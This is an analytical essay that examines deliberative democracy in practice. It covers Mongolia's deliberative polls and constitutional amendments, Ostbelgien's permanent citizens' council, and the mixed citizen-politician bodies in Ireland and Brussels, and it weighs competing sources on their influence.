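Accounts of the law disagree about how much of the constitution it covers. Deliberative Democracy Lab's *Deliberative Polling® Leads to New Constitutional Amendment in Mongolia*, from Fishkin's laboratory, describes a poll as compulsory before parliament can consider any amendment. The legal text is much narrower. It is in the Parliament of Mongolia's *Монгол Улсын Үндсэн хуульд нэмэлт, өөрчлөлт оруулах журмын тухай* (2010), the law on how to amend the constitution, which parliament changed on the day it passed the polling law. The change requires a poll for four provisions:

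- Article 5(4), on the state's role in the economy
- Article 20, on parliament as the highest organ of state power
- Article 30(1), on the president as head of state
- Article 41(1), on the prime minister as leader of the government

Articles 20 and 30(1) also appear in the same law's list of provisions that nobody may amend. Parliament also revised that list on the same day, so the overlap is probably a drafting mistake. Read literally, the law leaves only two clauses that parliament could amend after holding a poll. Article 21(1), which sets the number of chambers and members, was not among the four clauses that require a poll.

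If a poll supports amending one of the four provisions, parliament must take up the question. The amendment law sets no deadline for doing so and attaches no consequence to a poll that goes against a proposal.

Sources also disagree about the majority an amendment needs. The law requires three quarters of all members, present or not. CDDRL says Mongolia amended its constitution in 2019 "by a two-thirds vote", but two thirds of all members is the threshold for calling an optional referendum on an amendment.

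Parliament sets the themes of a poll and appoints a Deliberative Council to run it. The council writes the questions, nominates the experts and reports the results with recommendations. Parliament can modify or reject the recommendations, much as Ireland's parliament can reword an assembly's proposal.

### The poll of April 2017

Parliament called the first national poll on 7 April 2017, three weeks before it took place. Its resolution, *Монгол Улсын Үндсэн хуульд нэмэлт, өөрчлөлт оруулах асуудлаар анхдугаар зөвлөлдөх санал асуулга* (2017), set six themes: checks between parliament and government, the president's powers, a professional civil service, local government, the accountability of officials and judges, and a second chamber.

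The National Statistical Office drew 1,568 people from randomly selected households and interviewed 1,515 of them. It invited 785 to the capital, Ulaanbaatar, and 669 came for the weekend of 29 and 30 April. Fishkin and Zandanshatar (2017), in *Deliberative Polling for Constitutional Change in Mongolia*, call this 85% acceptance rate extraordinarily high. It made self-selection a much smaller problem than in most citizens' panels.

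Participants discussed the proposals in small groups and put their questions to experts in televised sessions, then answered the survey again.

| Proposal | Support before | Support after | Amendments of November 2019 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prime minister appoints and dismisses ministers | 57% | 73% | Adopted |
| Second chamber of parliament | 61% | 30% | Not adopted |
| President elected by members of parliament and local councillors | 36% | 33% | Not adopted |
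| President limited to a single six-year term | 61.5% | 41% | Adopted |

Support for the second chamber fell by half in two days. The share of people who thought it would keep effective watch on the lower house dropped from 70% to 38%. More people agreed that the same parties would control both chambers (59%, up from 43%) and that it would create too many politicians (57%, up from 48%).

Electing the president indirectly was unpopular from the start, so deliberation made little difference to the overall result. It did weaken one argument for the idea, as agreement that an indirectly elected president would stand above politics fell from 55% to 38%. Both before and after deliberation, about four in five participants thought a directly elected president could speak better for everyone.

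Nine of the ten most popular proposals after the deliberation were about making government honest and competent, for example by protecting civil servants and judges from political pressure. Many of these had also been popular beforehand.

### From the poll to the amendments of 2019

A working group of 26 members of parliament had a draft ready by 25 May 2017. The MPP's leaders wanted to put it to a referendum alongside the presidential election on 26 June, but the law required 65 days' notice. Parliament cut this to 21 days, then dropped the plan after critics objected that nobody could understand the amendments in three weeks. A public consultation ran until September, and the amendments took another two years.

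All 63 members who voted on 14 November 2019 approved the amendments, according to News.MN's *Mongolian Constitution amended for second time* (2019). That was six more than the law required. The amendments gave the prime minister full authority to appoint and dismiss the cabinet, as The Himalayan Times' *Mongolia amends constitution in bid to end political instability* reports. Poll participants had clearly wanted this, but it was already on parliament's own list before the poll, so the MPP might well have adopted it anyway.

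The two proposals that parliament dropped are better evidence of the poll's influence. Fishkin and Zandanshatar say the poll screened both out, and note that each was mainly one party's idea. A second chamber was mostly the idea of the opposition Democratic Party, which had nine seats and couldn't have passed it without the MPP. Indirect election of the president was mostly the idea of the MPP, which had the votes to enact it alone. Yet the draft left it out less than four weeks after the poll, which is the best sign that participants stopped something the majority party wanted.

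Parliament went against the poll on the president's term, adopting a single six-year term in 2019 although support for it had fallen to 41%. The Asia Pacific Foundation of Canada's *Mongolia amends 1992 Constitution* lists the term among the three notable changes that year. It also reports that President Battulga vetoed an earlier version and that parliament then reached an agreement with him. Parliament may have had other reasons for the term limit by then.

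In a letter to Fishkin that CDDRL quotes, Zandanshatar wrote that "most of the major changes" could be traced to issues the citizens had discussed. This is accurate but is weak evidence of their influence, because they also discussed the single term, which most of them didn't support. Odonkhuu later took a more favorable view of the poll, crediting it in *Mongolia's Long, Participatory Route to Constitutional Reforms* with letting randomly selected Mongolians influence both the agenda and the outcome.

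### Odonkhuu's objections and the reply

In June 2017 Odonkhuu warned that the poll could merely lend legitimacy to the actors already pushing for reform. Fishkin and Zandanshatar replied that September. None of the three was a neutral observer, since Fishkin's centre had advised on the poll, Zandanshatar had sponsored the law, and Odonkhuu later joined the council that ran the second poll.

**The agenda.** Odonkhuu objected that the MPP had chosen all the themes. The reply says that two cross-party working groups prepared the agenda after wide public consultation. Parliament's resolution mostly supports Odonkhuu. Under its six themes it lists more specific points, several of them finished proposals, including the exact method of electing the president. The opposition got its second chamber onto the list, and the MPP's own plan for the presidency failed, so setting the agenda didn't guarantee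 the majority the results it wanted. But the majority could keep a question off the list. None of the themes mentioned the electoral system, which had just given the MPP 85% of the seats for 45% of the vote.

The MPP majority also appointed all eight members of the council, and Odonkhuu saw nothing to protect their independence. The members included a former foreign minister, a law professor, the head of the chamber of commerce and the abbot of the country's leading monastery. Fishkin and Zandanshatar call them distinguished civic leaders with final authority over the process, but that doesn't address whether their independence was protected. The council did show some independence in practice. The working group cited the poll in support of creating a State Control Organization, a powerful new body to supervise officials, but the council had written in its recommendations that participants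 learned about "means and mechanisms" of accountability rather than about creating a constitutional body.

Odonkhuu says the briefing booklet wasn't available until the day of the second poll. Fishkin and Zandanshatar reply that virtually everyone had it "either before the weekend or on arrival". Even by their account, anyone who got it on arrival had almost no time to read its 59 pages before the discussions began. They saw participants turning to its summary pages during the discussions, so people did use it. But they don't say how many received it earlier, so the complaint about lateness holds for an unknown share of participants.

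Odonkhuu counted five pages in the briefing booklet on the State Control Organization, with arguments slanted in its favour, and one or two pages on each of the other 13 issues. Fishkin and Zandanshatar quote him as saying that all the other issues got only two pages, and object that the booklet was much longer than that would imply. He makes no such claim in the article as it stands, and the booklet's total length doesn't explain why one proposal got so much more space. Their better answer is that each of 18 proposals had a page setting out arguments for and against side by side, and that moderators pointed people to it. This would have limited the damage from a slanted chapter but not removed it.

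Odonkhuu also wrote that nearly all the experts favoured putting a civil service council into the constitution. The reply describes the sessions in general as having "competing experts" but does not cover the session on the council.

Participants were mostly satisfied. About 79% found the briefing materials valuable, and 96% said their moderator gave everyone a chance to take part. 68% agreed that the moderator tried to make sure the group considered opposing arguments, and 17% thought the moderator sometimes pushed a view. These ratings are good evidence of how the groups ran but weaker evidence of balance, because people new to a subject can't easily tell what a briefing booklet has left out.

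Fishkin and Zandanshatar's reply is much stronger on the survey questions. They say that two of the questions Odonkhuu quoted weren't in the questionnaire, and that he quoted a third without its balanced introduction. Participants rated each proposal from 0 (strongly oppose) to 10 (strongly support), a standard format that doesn't steer participants towards support.

Even so, a neutral scale can't stop politicians from reading too much into the answers. Almost everyone wants officials to be accountable, so a high score for accountability doesn't show support for any particular new institution. Odonkhuu accused the working group of treating general approval as support for the State Control Organization, and the reply doesn't address this. A similar argument arose over the next poll.

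### The poll and amendment of 2023

Parliament next amended the constitution in August 2022, without a national poll. The Constitutional Court had struck down a 2019 rule that let only the prime minister and four other ministers keep their seats in parliament. On 24 August parliament changed the amendment law so that it could bring the constitution into line with the ruling, and it amended the constitution the next day. The rule was in Article 39, which was not on the 2017 list, but the episode shows that a procedure has little protection when parliament can rewrite it in a day.

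That same month, parliament ordered the government to draft amendments on the number of members and the electoral system. Parliament did not call a second deliberative poll until December. That poll also covered civil rights, the economy and social problems.

Parliament chose the council more openly this time. According to the Parliament of Mongolia (2023), a working group picked 11 members from 136 nominees by secret vote, and Odonkhuu was one of them. His own account, *Will Recent Constitutional Amendments Promote Political Pluralism in Mongolia?*, describes how politicians still influenced the questions. The council wrote 57 questions. A parliamentary committee recommended cutting the number, rewording some and adding one on a full revision of the constitution, and the council ended up with 22.

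The statistical office surveyed 1,570 people, and 795 of them met in Ulaanbaatar on 14 and 15 February 2023. The council's report, the Parliament of Mongolia's *Recommendations based on the results of the “Deliberate and Resolve” Deliberative Polling*, contains 22 recommendations, several of which relate to the amendment that followed.

| What the council recommended | What parliament did |
|---|---|
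| Pass the laws needed to carry out the 2019 amendments | Half of the 30 laws were still missing at the time of the poll; a new law on political parties followed in July 2023 |
| No need to revise the constitution | Amended Article 21(1) on 31 May 2023 |
| Improve parliament's capacity to represent citizens | Enlarged parliament from 76 members to 126 |
| Create a legal basis for combining majority and proportional elections | Wrote a mixed system into the constitution, with 78 majority seats and 48 proportional ones |

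The second row probably doesn't show open defiance, because Mongolian law distinguishes revising the whole constitution from amending an article, and the committee had added a question on full revision. However, Odonkhuu reports that most participants also opposed frequent amendments, and this amendment was the third in four years.

CDDRL says 82% of participants supported a larger parliament. Odonkhuu says the question was about parliament's capacity to represent citizens, which could also have meant electing more women, reducing the role of money or letting Mongolians abroad vote. His reading is more convincing because the council's recommendation mentions capacity and gives no number of seats. The government's own case for the change, *Монгол Улсын Үндсэн хуульд оруулах өөрчлөлтийн төслийн үзэл баримтлал*, also describes the result as support for greater capacity. It argues separately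 for a larger parliament, on the grounds that each member represented 27,000 people when Mongolia adopted the constitution and now represents 44,700.

The 82% also leaves out everyone without an opinion for or against, as does the 71% that CDDRL gives for a mixed electoral system. Otherwise, the amendment on the electoral system closely matches the poll. Parliament could have introduced the mixed system by ordinary law, because the Constitutional Court had dropped its objection in June 2022. Putting it in the constitution stops a ruling party from switching back just before an election, as governments had often done. The MPP gave up a system that had served it very well, but it and 20 other parties had already agreed to the idea of a mixed system eight months before the poll.

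The exact numbers didn't come from the poll. The government proposed 152 members, half of them elected proportionally. In May, more than 62,000 people attended meetings that members of parliament held in their districts, and parliament then reduced the total to 126. The Democratic Party had asked for that number, and it also proposed the final split, which cut the proportional share to 38%. Many members said people at the meetings preferred local representatives. So the meetings, which were open to anyone, seem to have changed the details more than the poll's random sample did. On 31 May, 66 of the 68 members present voted for the amendment.

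### The National Wealth Fund poll of 2026

Zandanshatar chaired parliament during the 2023 poll and later became prime minister. In 2026 his government began a third national poll, on how to save and share the country's mining revenue through a National Wealth Fund. CentralAsia (2026) reported that the first stage, a survey of 1,570 people, would run from 27 March to 3 April, and that a meeting in Ulaanbaatar was planned for 11 and 12 April. Participants in 2023 had supported a professionally managed, politically independent fund aimed at reducing inequality and poverty.

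The government called this poll by its own resolution to build agreement on the fund, not to prepare a constitutional amendment. Parliament's duty to take up an amendment that a poll supports therefore didn't apply, and use of the results would depend on the government's interest in them. On 27 March, the day the survey began, parliament accepted Zandanshatar's resignation. He was to stay on as acting prime minister until parliament appointed a successor, according to Qazinform's *Mongolia's prime minister steps down*. It remains unclear whether the April meeting went ahead or led to any change in the fund.

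## Ostbelgien, 2019–2026: a permanent council and a parliament that must answer

The German-speaking Community of Belgium, or Ostbelgien, has about 77,000 inhabitants and a parliament that makes laws on subjects such as education and health. On 25 February 2019 the parliament passed a law, called a decree, that set up a permanent system of citizens' assemblies. A standing council chosen by lot picks each assembly's subject and later checks what politicians have done with that assembly's recommendations. British Columbia's assembly and Gdańsk's panels had no such body to follow up their proposals.

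Politicians and experts designed the system without any public demand for it. After trying a 20-person panel on childcare in 2017, the parliament turned to the G1000, a Belgian organisation that promotes citizens' assemblies. The G1000 convened 14 experts, including David Farrell, who had studied the Irish assemblies, and Marcin Gerwin, who had run the panels in Gdańsk. The Christian Democrats thought the resulting plan went too far. Vivant, a small anti-system party, thought it required too little of politicians once they had the recommendations. With an election three months away, both parties voted for it anyway, and the decree passed unanimously. Niessen and Reuchamps, who were both among the 14 experts, describe these events in *Institutionalising Citizen Deliberation in Parliament* (2022). Reuchamps has also co-written much of the later research on the system, so independent evaluations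 are scarce.

### The Council and the assemblies

*Designing a Permanent Deliberative Citizens’ Assembly* (Niessen and Reuchamps, 2019) includes an English translation of the decree. Its original rules were as follows.

| | Citizens' Council | Citizens' assembly |
|---|---|---|
| Members | 24 | 25 to 50 |
| Drawn from | Former assembly members | Residents aged 16 or over, including foreign nationals |
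| Term | 18 months, with a third replaced every six months | One topic |
| Work | Chooses the topic, organises the assembly, monitors the results | Writes recommendations |
| Decisions | By consensus, or failing that by two thirds | By consensus, or failing that by four fifths |

A permanent secretary, who belongs to the parliament's staff, supports both bodies. She handles the budget and logistics and takes instructions from the Council.

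There were no former assembly members in 2019, so the first Council had a different make-up. The six parties in parliament each named one citizen, six members came from the 2017 panel, and a lottery among residents filled the other 12 seats. Of the 1,000 residents invited, 115 (11.5%) accepted, well above the 4% median in the OECD's data.

Because the Council sets the agenda, the governing majority can't keep an awkward subject off it, as Mongolia's could. Separating the Council from the assemblies also stops the people who write the recommendations from choosing a question to suit the answer they want. But the Council has a lot of influence over an assembly, since it writes the question and chooses the moderators and experts. It is also probably less representative of the population than an assembly, because its members have volunteered twice.

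Originally, two Council members, a party group, the government or 100 residents could propose a topic. The topic had to fall within the Community's powers unless the Presidium, a steering body on which all the party groups sit, allowed an exception. For its first call, in 2019, the Council considered only suggestions from the public. It received 23 and dropped ten because the Community had no power over the subject or because they were too specific to one place or one person's experience. It then asked the public to support the other 13. Only two, care workers and inclusive education, reached 100 signatures, so they became the subjects of the first two assemblies. The Council widened the question about care workers to include the people who receive care.

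### From the assembly to the committee room

The care assembly first met in March 2020, stopped because of the pandemic and resumed in September. Its members heard from nurses, carers, managers and nursing teachers over four one-day meetings. Some members preferred the German way of training carers, which requires no university course and pays trainees a wage. One of the assembly's 14 recommendations was to offer several kinds of training and let students move easily between them.

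Like every recommendation, it then went through a fixed procedure.

1. The Presidium sends the recommendations to a parliamentary committee. At a public sitting, a delegation from the assembly presents them and discusses them with the committee and the ministers responsible.
2. The committee and the ministers write an opinion on each recommendation, stating whether and how they intend to carry it out. They must give separate reasons for any refusal.
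3. At another public sitting, usually four to six weeks after the first, the committee discusses its opinion with the assembly's members.
4. Over the following year, the permanent secretary reports to the Council on progress, and the Council can put questions to the committee and the ministers.
5. Within a year of the sitting on the opinion, the committee holds a further public sitting to review what has happened. The two sides can agree to hold more.

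*Le Parlement de la Communauté germanophone comme laboratoire de participation citoyenne* (Gebauer, Sautter and Reuchamps, 2024) reports that the politicians agreed there was a problem with nurses' training but disagreed with the recommended solution. They said they couldn't act without consulting Belgium's Flemish and French-speaking Communities, and they worried that the quality of training would fall. Instead, they proposed making it easier for people with earlier vocational training in care to continue their studies. *From citizens to parliamentarians, and back* (Gebauer, Sautter and Reuchamps, 2022) dates the final sitting on the care recommendations to 30 March 2022.

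### Which steps are binding

Parliament has to hold the sittings, write the opinion and give reasons for refusals, but it doesn't have to accept any of the assemblies' proposals. In the legal analysis *Der deutschsprachige Bürgerdialog aus rechtlicher Sicht*, Clarenne (2023) explains that the decree's sponsors did not make the proposals binding because they believed the Belgian constitution ruled out giving the assemblies power to decide.

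The decree sets no penalty if parliament misses a step. Only the final sitting has a deadline, so a committee could put off the first hearing or its opinion for months without clearly breaking the rules. The Council can complain, but the decree gives it no way to force a committee to meet.

An assembly member might try to sue for a reasoned opinion from parliament, which Clarenne counts among the individual rights that the decree gives members. But a lawsuit could backfire. In 2020 the Council of State, which advises Belgian legislatures on draft laws, found a similar plan for Wallonia compatible with the constitution, partly because the Walloon parliament would have no duty to debate the recommendations. Ostbelgien's parliament does have that duty, and the decree's sponsors avoided asking for the Council's opinion in 2019 because they feared a damaging answer. A court asked to enforce the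 duty might first ask whether the decree could lawfully impose it. Clarenne recommends amending the constitution to remove the doubt.

In practice, parliament completed the whole procedure for the assemblies on care and inclusive education, and gave its reasons in public.

### Uptake of the first 45 recommendations

Gebauer, Sautter and Reuchamps sorted the politicians' answers into four groups, with two people classifying each recommendation independently. "Full support" means that politicians accepted a recommendation unchanged. "Partial support" covers minor changes, which kept the aim but altered the means, and major ones, which altered the aim or used the recommendation only as inspiration. "Exists already" means that politicians thought the measure was already in place. These responses count as positive if politicians promised to make the measure more visible or accessible, and negative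 if they saw no need to act. A recommendation counts as refused if either parliament or the government rejected it completely.

| | Care | Inclusive education |
|---|---|---|
| Full support | 2 (14%) | 6 (19%) |
| Partial support, minor changes | 3 (21%) | 4 (13%) |
| Partial support, major changes | 4 (29%) | 7 (23%) |
| Exists already, positive response | 4 (29%) | 2 (6%) |
| Exists already, negative response | 0 | 3 (10%) |
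| Refused | 1 (7%) | 9 (29%) |
| Total | 14 | 31 |

For the two assemblies together, uptake is 18% if only full support counts, 33% if minor changes are included and 58% if major changes are too. The 58% figure is too generous because it includes the recommendation on nurses' training, where politicians replaced the members' solution with their own. But Gebauer and colleagues overstate the changes when they write that politicians often changed the basic aim of most recommendations. By their own count, this happened to only 11 of the 45.

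Other answers were more straightforward. The care assembly wanted care home residents to help run the homes, and politicians agreed but applied this only to new projects. The one care recommendation they refused, on easier access to people's records, fell outside the Community's powers. On inclusive education, they refused several proposals for theme days and discussion spaces, which they considered symbolic or already covered by broader recommendations.

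### What politicians carried out

These figures measure what politicians said they supported by 2022, when it was too early to judge what they would carry out. *Citizens' Dialogue in East Belgium with impact*, an article by Mehr Demokratie, a German group that campaigns for more direct democracy, summarises an official report on 2019 to 2024. It covers the first four assemblies, on care, inclusive education, affordable housing and digitalisation, and finds that 41 of their recommendations had some effect.

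Seven of the 41 came from the care assembly and 20 from the housing assembly, which leaves 14 for inclusive education and digitalisation together. Yet the researchers had counted 17 recommendations with full or partial support on inclusive education alone. Either some of the supported recommendations had no effect or the two counts use different standards. The housing assembly produced 45 ideas, according to the title of Mehr Demokratie's article *45 ideas on the future of housing*. If each was a separate recommendation, fewer than half had any effect.

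Some of the changes were substantial. Care homes now have relatives' councils and ombudspersons. Students training for jobs with staff shortages, such as nursing, can get a scholarship. They must repay it if they later do that job outside Ostbelgien. In 2022 parliament created an advisory board for people with disabilities. The government also set staffing standards for care and raised pay in the sector by about 12% on average.

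As with Gdańsk's panels, it's hard to know how much of this the assemblies caused. Gebauer and colleagues found that the recommendation to improve care workers' conditions matched reforms already under way, so the pay rise might have happened anyway. The ban on smartphones in schools may be stronger evidence of the assemblies' influence. According to Carnegie UK's *The Ostbelgien Model*, an assembly proposed a partial ban in 2022, a later group called for a total one, and a total ban took effect in 2025. But this sequence doesn't show what the government would have done without them.

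Later assemblies dealt with the integration of immigrants and with students' skills. Minutes from *Ausschuss IV*, a committee of the parliament (PDG), record a meeting on the recommendations of a seventh assembly.

### Early problems and changes to the rules

Many early recommendations were vague or asked for things that already existed. Nobody had told the members which powers the Community had or what it was already doing. The health minister answered questions at the care assembly's first meeting, but otherwise politicians and officials had no part in its work until the hearings. This kept the assembly independent, but members learned too late that some of their ideas were unworkable.

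The assembly on inclusive education also lost members. The pandemic interrupted it several times, and the decree doesn't allow replacements once an assembly has begun. Some subgroups shrank, and the full assembly discussed few of the recommendations. Members didn't want to delete one another's unfinished ideas, so they sent parliament 31 recommendations, many of them weak. This probably explains much of the difference between the two assemblies' refusal rates.

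The Council responded by making assemblies larger and giving members an information booklet at the start. *The Ostbelgien Model* (Velghe, Bottin and colleagues, 2025) reports that organisers also encouraged members to explain the purpose of each recommendation, so that politicians could still use an idea if its exact wording wouldn't work as law. The assemblies had a different moderator and a new way of drafting from the third one on. Gebauer and colleagues thought members had become noticeably better at framing recommendations by the fourth.

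The Council became more active too. The decree only required it to receive progress reports, but it now regularly arranges informal meetings with ministers and committee chairs. Its representatives can also sit in on committee meetings to check that politicians have understood what the assembly meant.

Parliament amended the decree after five years with the support of every party group, as Pesch reported for the broadcaster BRF. Velghe and colleagues describe the main changes. Any suggestion from the public is now eligible, because parliament abolished the 100-signature rule after topics rarely reached that number. Parliament also replaced the target of one to three assemblies a year with five per parliamentary term, since the staff and the Council couldn't follow up several sets of recommendations at once. The Council must now choose at least one topic that the Presidium has proposed.

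That last change brings the assemblies closer to parliament's own plans, which should mean fewer refusals. It could also make uptake a worse measure of influence, because politicians may ask about things they already intend to do. Velghe and colleagues welcome the chance for earlier public input but think parliament's control over the agenda needs monitoring.

### Do politicians decide differently when they have to give reasons?

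The "exists already" group is some evidence that they do. For six of those nine recommendations, politicians admitted that people couldn't easily find, understand or use what was already there, and were willing to improve it. If they had been free to ignore the report, they might never have looked into these problems.

There is less evidence that the duty to respond changes bigger decisions. Politicians fully supported several recommendations that fitted their existing reforms, and Gebauer and colleagues couldn't tell whether this was cherry-picking. The researchers relied heavily on parliament's final reports, which contain the reasons politicians were willing to publish. There is also no comparable set of recommendations that parliament was free to ignore.

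The rule may also encourage politicians to describe a refusal as partial support, because they owe a separate justification only when they refuse. There is no evidence that anyone did this deliberately, but the answer on nurses' training comes close to a polite refusal.

Even a poor reason satisfies the decree. Any political harm from giving one depends on who is paying attention, and the assemblies have attracted little media coverage. Gebauer and colleagues suggest that their everyday topics and friendly discussions gave journalists no conflict to report. Members of parliament can also stray from the recommendations. BRF reported that the first speaker in the debate on the care recommendations said she didn't want to judge their quality and talked about the shortage of nurses instead.

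The follow-up sitting probably puts more pressure on politicians than the written reasons do, because they have to face the same citizens again. Ireland's Convention stopped meeting long before the government answered its last reports, but in Ostbelgien the Council can still ask questions. Anna Stuers, the permanent secretary, says participants felt politicians took them seriously, though she helps run the system. Mechtilde Neuens, a former participant who became a member of parliament, was more cautious in a debate reported by BRF. She said some recommendations can't be carried out and others take longer than a year, so the government needs to keep reporting on them.

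On this evidence, a required response can get politicians to fix small problems and explain their larger decisions, but it hasn't clearly made them do anything costly that they opposed.

### A model for larger places?

A panel's margin of error hardly depends on the size of the population, so an assembly of 50 would represent ten million people about as accurately as it represents Ostbelgien's 77,000.

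Personal contact would be harder to copy. Most members of Ostbelgien's parliament have another job and regularly meet the people they represent, and a few Council members can arrange to talk to a minister. A much larger share of residents also comes into contact with the system than would in a large country. Clarenne cites an estimate that a resident has a 67% chance of being drawn in their lifetime, which must mean receiving an invitation. If one assembly a year sends out 1,000 letters, a person's chance of receiving at least one over 65 years is about two thirds, but the chance of getting a seat is only about 5%. In a population a hundred times larger, the same number of letters would reach about one person in a hundred over that period.

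The Community's small size also has drawbacks. Many subjects people care about lie outside its powers, and its staff couldn't manage three assemblies a year. A larger government would have wider powers and more staff, but its parties and interest groups would also have more to lose. Ostbelgien's topics, with the possible exception of integration, haven't divided people sharply, so they are a fairly easy test of whether a parliament will listen.

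The system is at least cheap and durable. Its 2019 budget was €90,000, far less than the Institute for Government's average cost for a single assembly. It survived the 2024 election and a change of government. Velghe and colleagues attribute its survival to the decree, which makes holding assemblies compulsory, and doubt that the systems in Brussels and Wallonia are as secure.

Mehr Demokratie lists Aachen, Lüneburg, Brussels and Paris among the places that have adapted the model. The larger ones changed it considerably. The Brussels region, with 1.2 million people, seats politicians and residents on the same committees, and Paris lets its standing assembly write bills.

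## Citizens and politicians in one chamber: Ireland and Brussels, 2012–2026

In Ostbelgien, citizens finish their recommendations before discussing them with the politicians who will judge them. A mixed chamber seats citizens and politicians together from the start, in the hope that politicians who helped write a proposal will defend it.

Referendum defeats in Canada made it attractive to seat politicians alongside citizens. British Columbia and Ontario kept politicians out of their assemblies, and the major parties then stayed out of the referendum campaigns. Farrell, Suiter and colleagues argue in *The effects of mixed membership in a deliberative forum* (2019) that the parties could defeat awkward reforms just by ignoring them.

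Politicians could take over a mixed chamber, especially when they have a personal stake in its decision. When the Irish government was planning a convention of citizens and politicians, one opposition member told parliament that best practice abroad was to leave elected representatives out.

### Who sat in the Irish Convention

Ireland's Convention on the Constitution, which met from 2012 to 2014, had 66 citizens, 33 politicians and a chair, Tom Arnold, a former charity head. A market research company recruited the citizens at random, aiming to match the population on sex, age, region, education and social class. Parties in the Irish parliament filled 29 of the politicians' seats in proportion to their strength, and members of the Northern Ireland Assembly took the other four. The parties chose their own members. Fine Gael's whip picked from volunteers, while Labour's parliamentarians voted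 on theirs.

The resolution that created the Convention did not say how it should run its debates. An Australian convention in 1998 had also combined politicians with ordinary citizens, though not randomly selected ones, and had used parliamentary procedure. The Irish organisers did more to protect the citizens. They seated them with politicians at tables of about eight, changed the tables between meetings and gave each table a trained facilitator. At their first meeting, members agreed to vote by secret ballot, so no party could check whether its politicians had followed instructions. Citizens also had twice as many votes as the politicians.

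### Who did the talking

In the public sessions, politicians tended to speak first. Farrell and colleagues were more interested in the private table discussions, where note-takers counted 560 contributions by citizens and 356 by politicians over eight weekends.

This 61–39 split is a raw count, though the researchers present it as if it allowed for the sizes of the two groups. Politicians held a third of the seats and made 39% of the contributions, which is about 27% more per head than citizens. That is more than "slightly", the researchers' word, but too little to call domination. A tick could also stand for a few words of agreement or a long speech, so the division of speaking time is unknown.

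Members' own impressions were mostly good. The researchers surveyed them at the end of each weekend, and citizens agreed in 14% of their answers that some participants had tended to dominate, and disagreed in 71%. Agreement among all members was highest, at 15 to 20%, on the weekends about the electoral system and parliamentary reform, the subjects politicians knew best, and ranged from 6 to 12% on the others. The researchers didn't ask who had dominated, and between a quarter and nearly half of the members didn't answer the survey.

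The researchers also interviewed nine citizens near the end. Most said the politicians had been helpful and had not tried to take over. A few described subtler influence, such as a politician guiding the note-taker on how to summarise the table's discussion.

A British experiment in 2015 had a worse result. Its organisers held one assembly of citizens only and, in a different city, one that also included politicians. Citizens in the mixed assembly were more likely to feel that some members dominated, and they mostly meant the politicians. Farrell and colleagues suggest that the Irish members had more time to get used to one another, because the Convention lasted 14 months and the British assemblies lasted only two weekends. This is plausible, since a citizen at the Convention's first meeting asked everyone not to let the politicians do all the talking, and one of those politicians later told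 parliament that friendships had formed at every table. However, the British experiment had a citizens-only assembly for comparison, which the Irish study lacked.

### Did the politicians change the results?

Politicians can influence a panel without talking much. Because the Irish parties chose their own Convention members, a group with an agenda could have volunteered. To test this, Farrell and colleagues used a survey of candidates from the 2011 election to place politicians on a scale from liberal to conservative. The 13 Convention members in the survey averaged 4.2, and 69 other elected politicians averaged 5.0. That gap is tiny compared with the range of party averages, which ran from −9.7 to 8.8, and a gap that large would appear by chance about a quarter of the time even if the groups didn't differ.

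The researchers still conclude that the politicians were somewhat more liberal than their colleagues, mainly because those who attended were more liberal than those who stayed away. Attendance did vary a lot, as 52 parliamentarians took turns in 29 seats over the Convention's lifetime, while only 75 people filled the 66 citizens' seats. But this is only weak evidence that liberal politicians packed the Convention.

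In a survey after the Convention closed, politicians were about 8 percentage points more likely than citizens to favour a given change to the constitution. This difference doesn't show that one group persuaded the other. The politicians can't have produced the result on same-sex marriage alone. The proposal won 79% of the vote, so if all 99 ordinary members voted and every politician supported it, about two thirds of the citizens did too. The politicians could more easily have decided the vote on the minimum age for presidential candidates, which only half of the members wanted to lower.

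The researchers think the politicians affected the result on only one subject, the electoral system. Politicians had won their seats under the existing system, and before the debate four of the seven who answered the survey opposed changing it, compared with seven of 24 citizens. Of the 31 members who answered, 20 supported change before the weekend and 17 did afterwards, because five turned against reform and two came to support it. Farrell and colleagues, who report these figures, write that opinion moved from favouring reform to opposing it, but 17 of 31 is still a majority in favour.

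We cannot tell whether politicians caused those few changes of mind. Ireland already elects its parliament by the single transferable vote, the system British Columbia's assembly wanted, so citizens could easily have heard the evidence and decided to keep it. Even so, the researchers sensibly recommend choosing the politicians by lottery as well, and keeping mixed bodies away from subjects in which politicians have a personal interest.

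Farrell and colleagues consider the government's control of the agenda a bigger problem. The government set eight of the Convention's ten topics and decided what to do with every recommendation. Politicians outside the Convention therefore had much more power over the outcome than its 33 politician members.

### How a Brussels committee works

Politicians in Ecolo, the French-speaking Belgian green party, thought the Irish Convention's mixed membership had helped its proposals win acceptance. From 2016 Ecolo proposed mixed committees in one Belgian parliament after another and lost every time. After the 2019 election it joined the Brussels regional government and persuaded its coalition partners to adopt the idea. On 13 December 2019 the regional parliament changed its rules by 60 votes to none, with 25 abstentions. A week later the French-speaking Brussels parliament, made up of the regional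 parliament's French-speaking members, did the same.

Vrydagh, Bottin and colleagues (2021) describe the system in *Les commissions délibératives entre parlementaires et citoyens tirés au sort*. Some of them, including Min Reuchamps, had advised the parliaments on its design. Reuchamps had also helped to design Ostbelgien's system.

| | Irish Convention | Brussels regional committee |
|---|---|---|
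| Citizens | 66 | 45 |
| Politicians | 33, chosen by their parties | 15, the members of the relevant standing committee |
| Work | Ten topics over 14 months | One topic, usually over four days |
| Citizens' votes | Count the same as politicians' votes | Advisory |
| Ballot | Secret for everyone | Secret for citizens, public for politicians |

The French-speaking parliament's committees have 36 citizens and 12 members of parliament. Both parliaments draw the citizens from residents aged 16 or over, including foreign nationals, and balance the group by gender, age, language, place of residence and education. According to Bertelsmann Stiftung's *Deliberative Committees*, citizens receive €73 a day and the organisers provide childcare. Someone who speaks neither French nor Dutch can bring a relative to interpret.

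Parliament can start a committee itself, or residents can ask for one. A suggestion with 100 signatures can stay on the parliaments' website for a year while its supporters collect another 900. Once it has 1,000, parliament has two months to decide whether to set up the committee. If parliament agrees, a support committee of outside experts and parliamentary staff rewrites the question. If it refuses, it has to publish its reasons, and residents can submit the suggestion again after a year.

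The citizens first hear evidence in public. They then work with the members of parliament in small private groups, and the whole committee votes on each recommendation. Citizens vote first, in secret, and the members then vote in public. Only the members' votes decide whether the committee adopts a recommendation. If a majority of citizens votes one way and a majority of members votes the other way or abstains, those members must explain why. For example, if all 45 citizens vote to close a street to cars and eight of the 15 members vote against, the recommendation fails and the eight must explain their votes.

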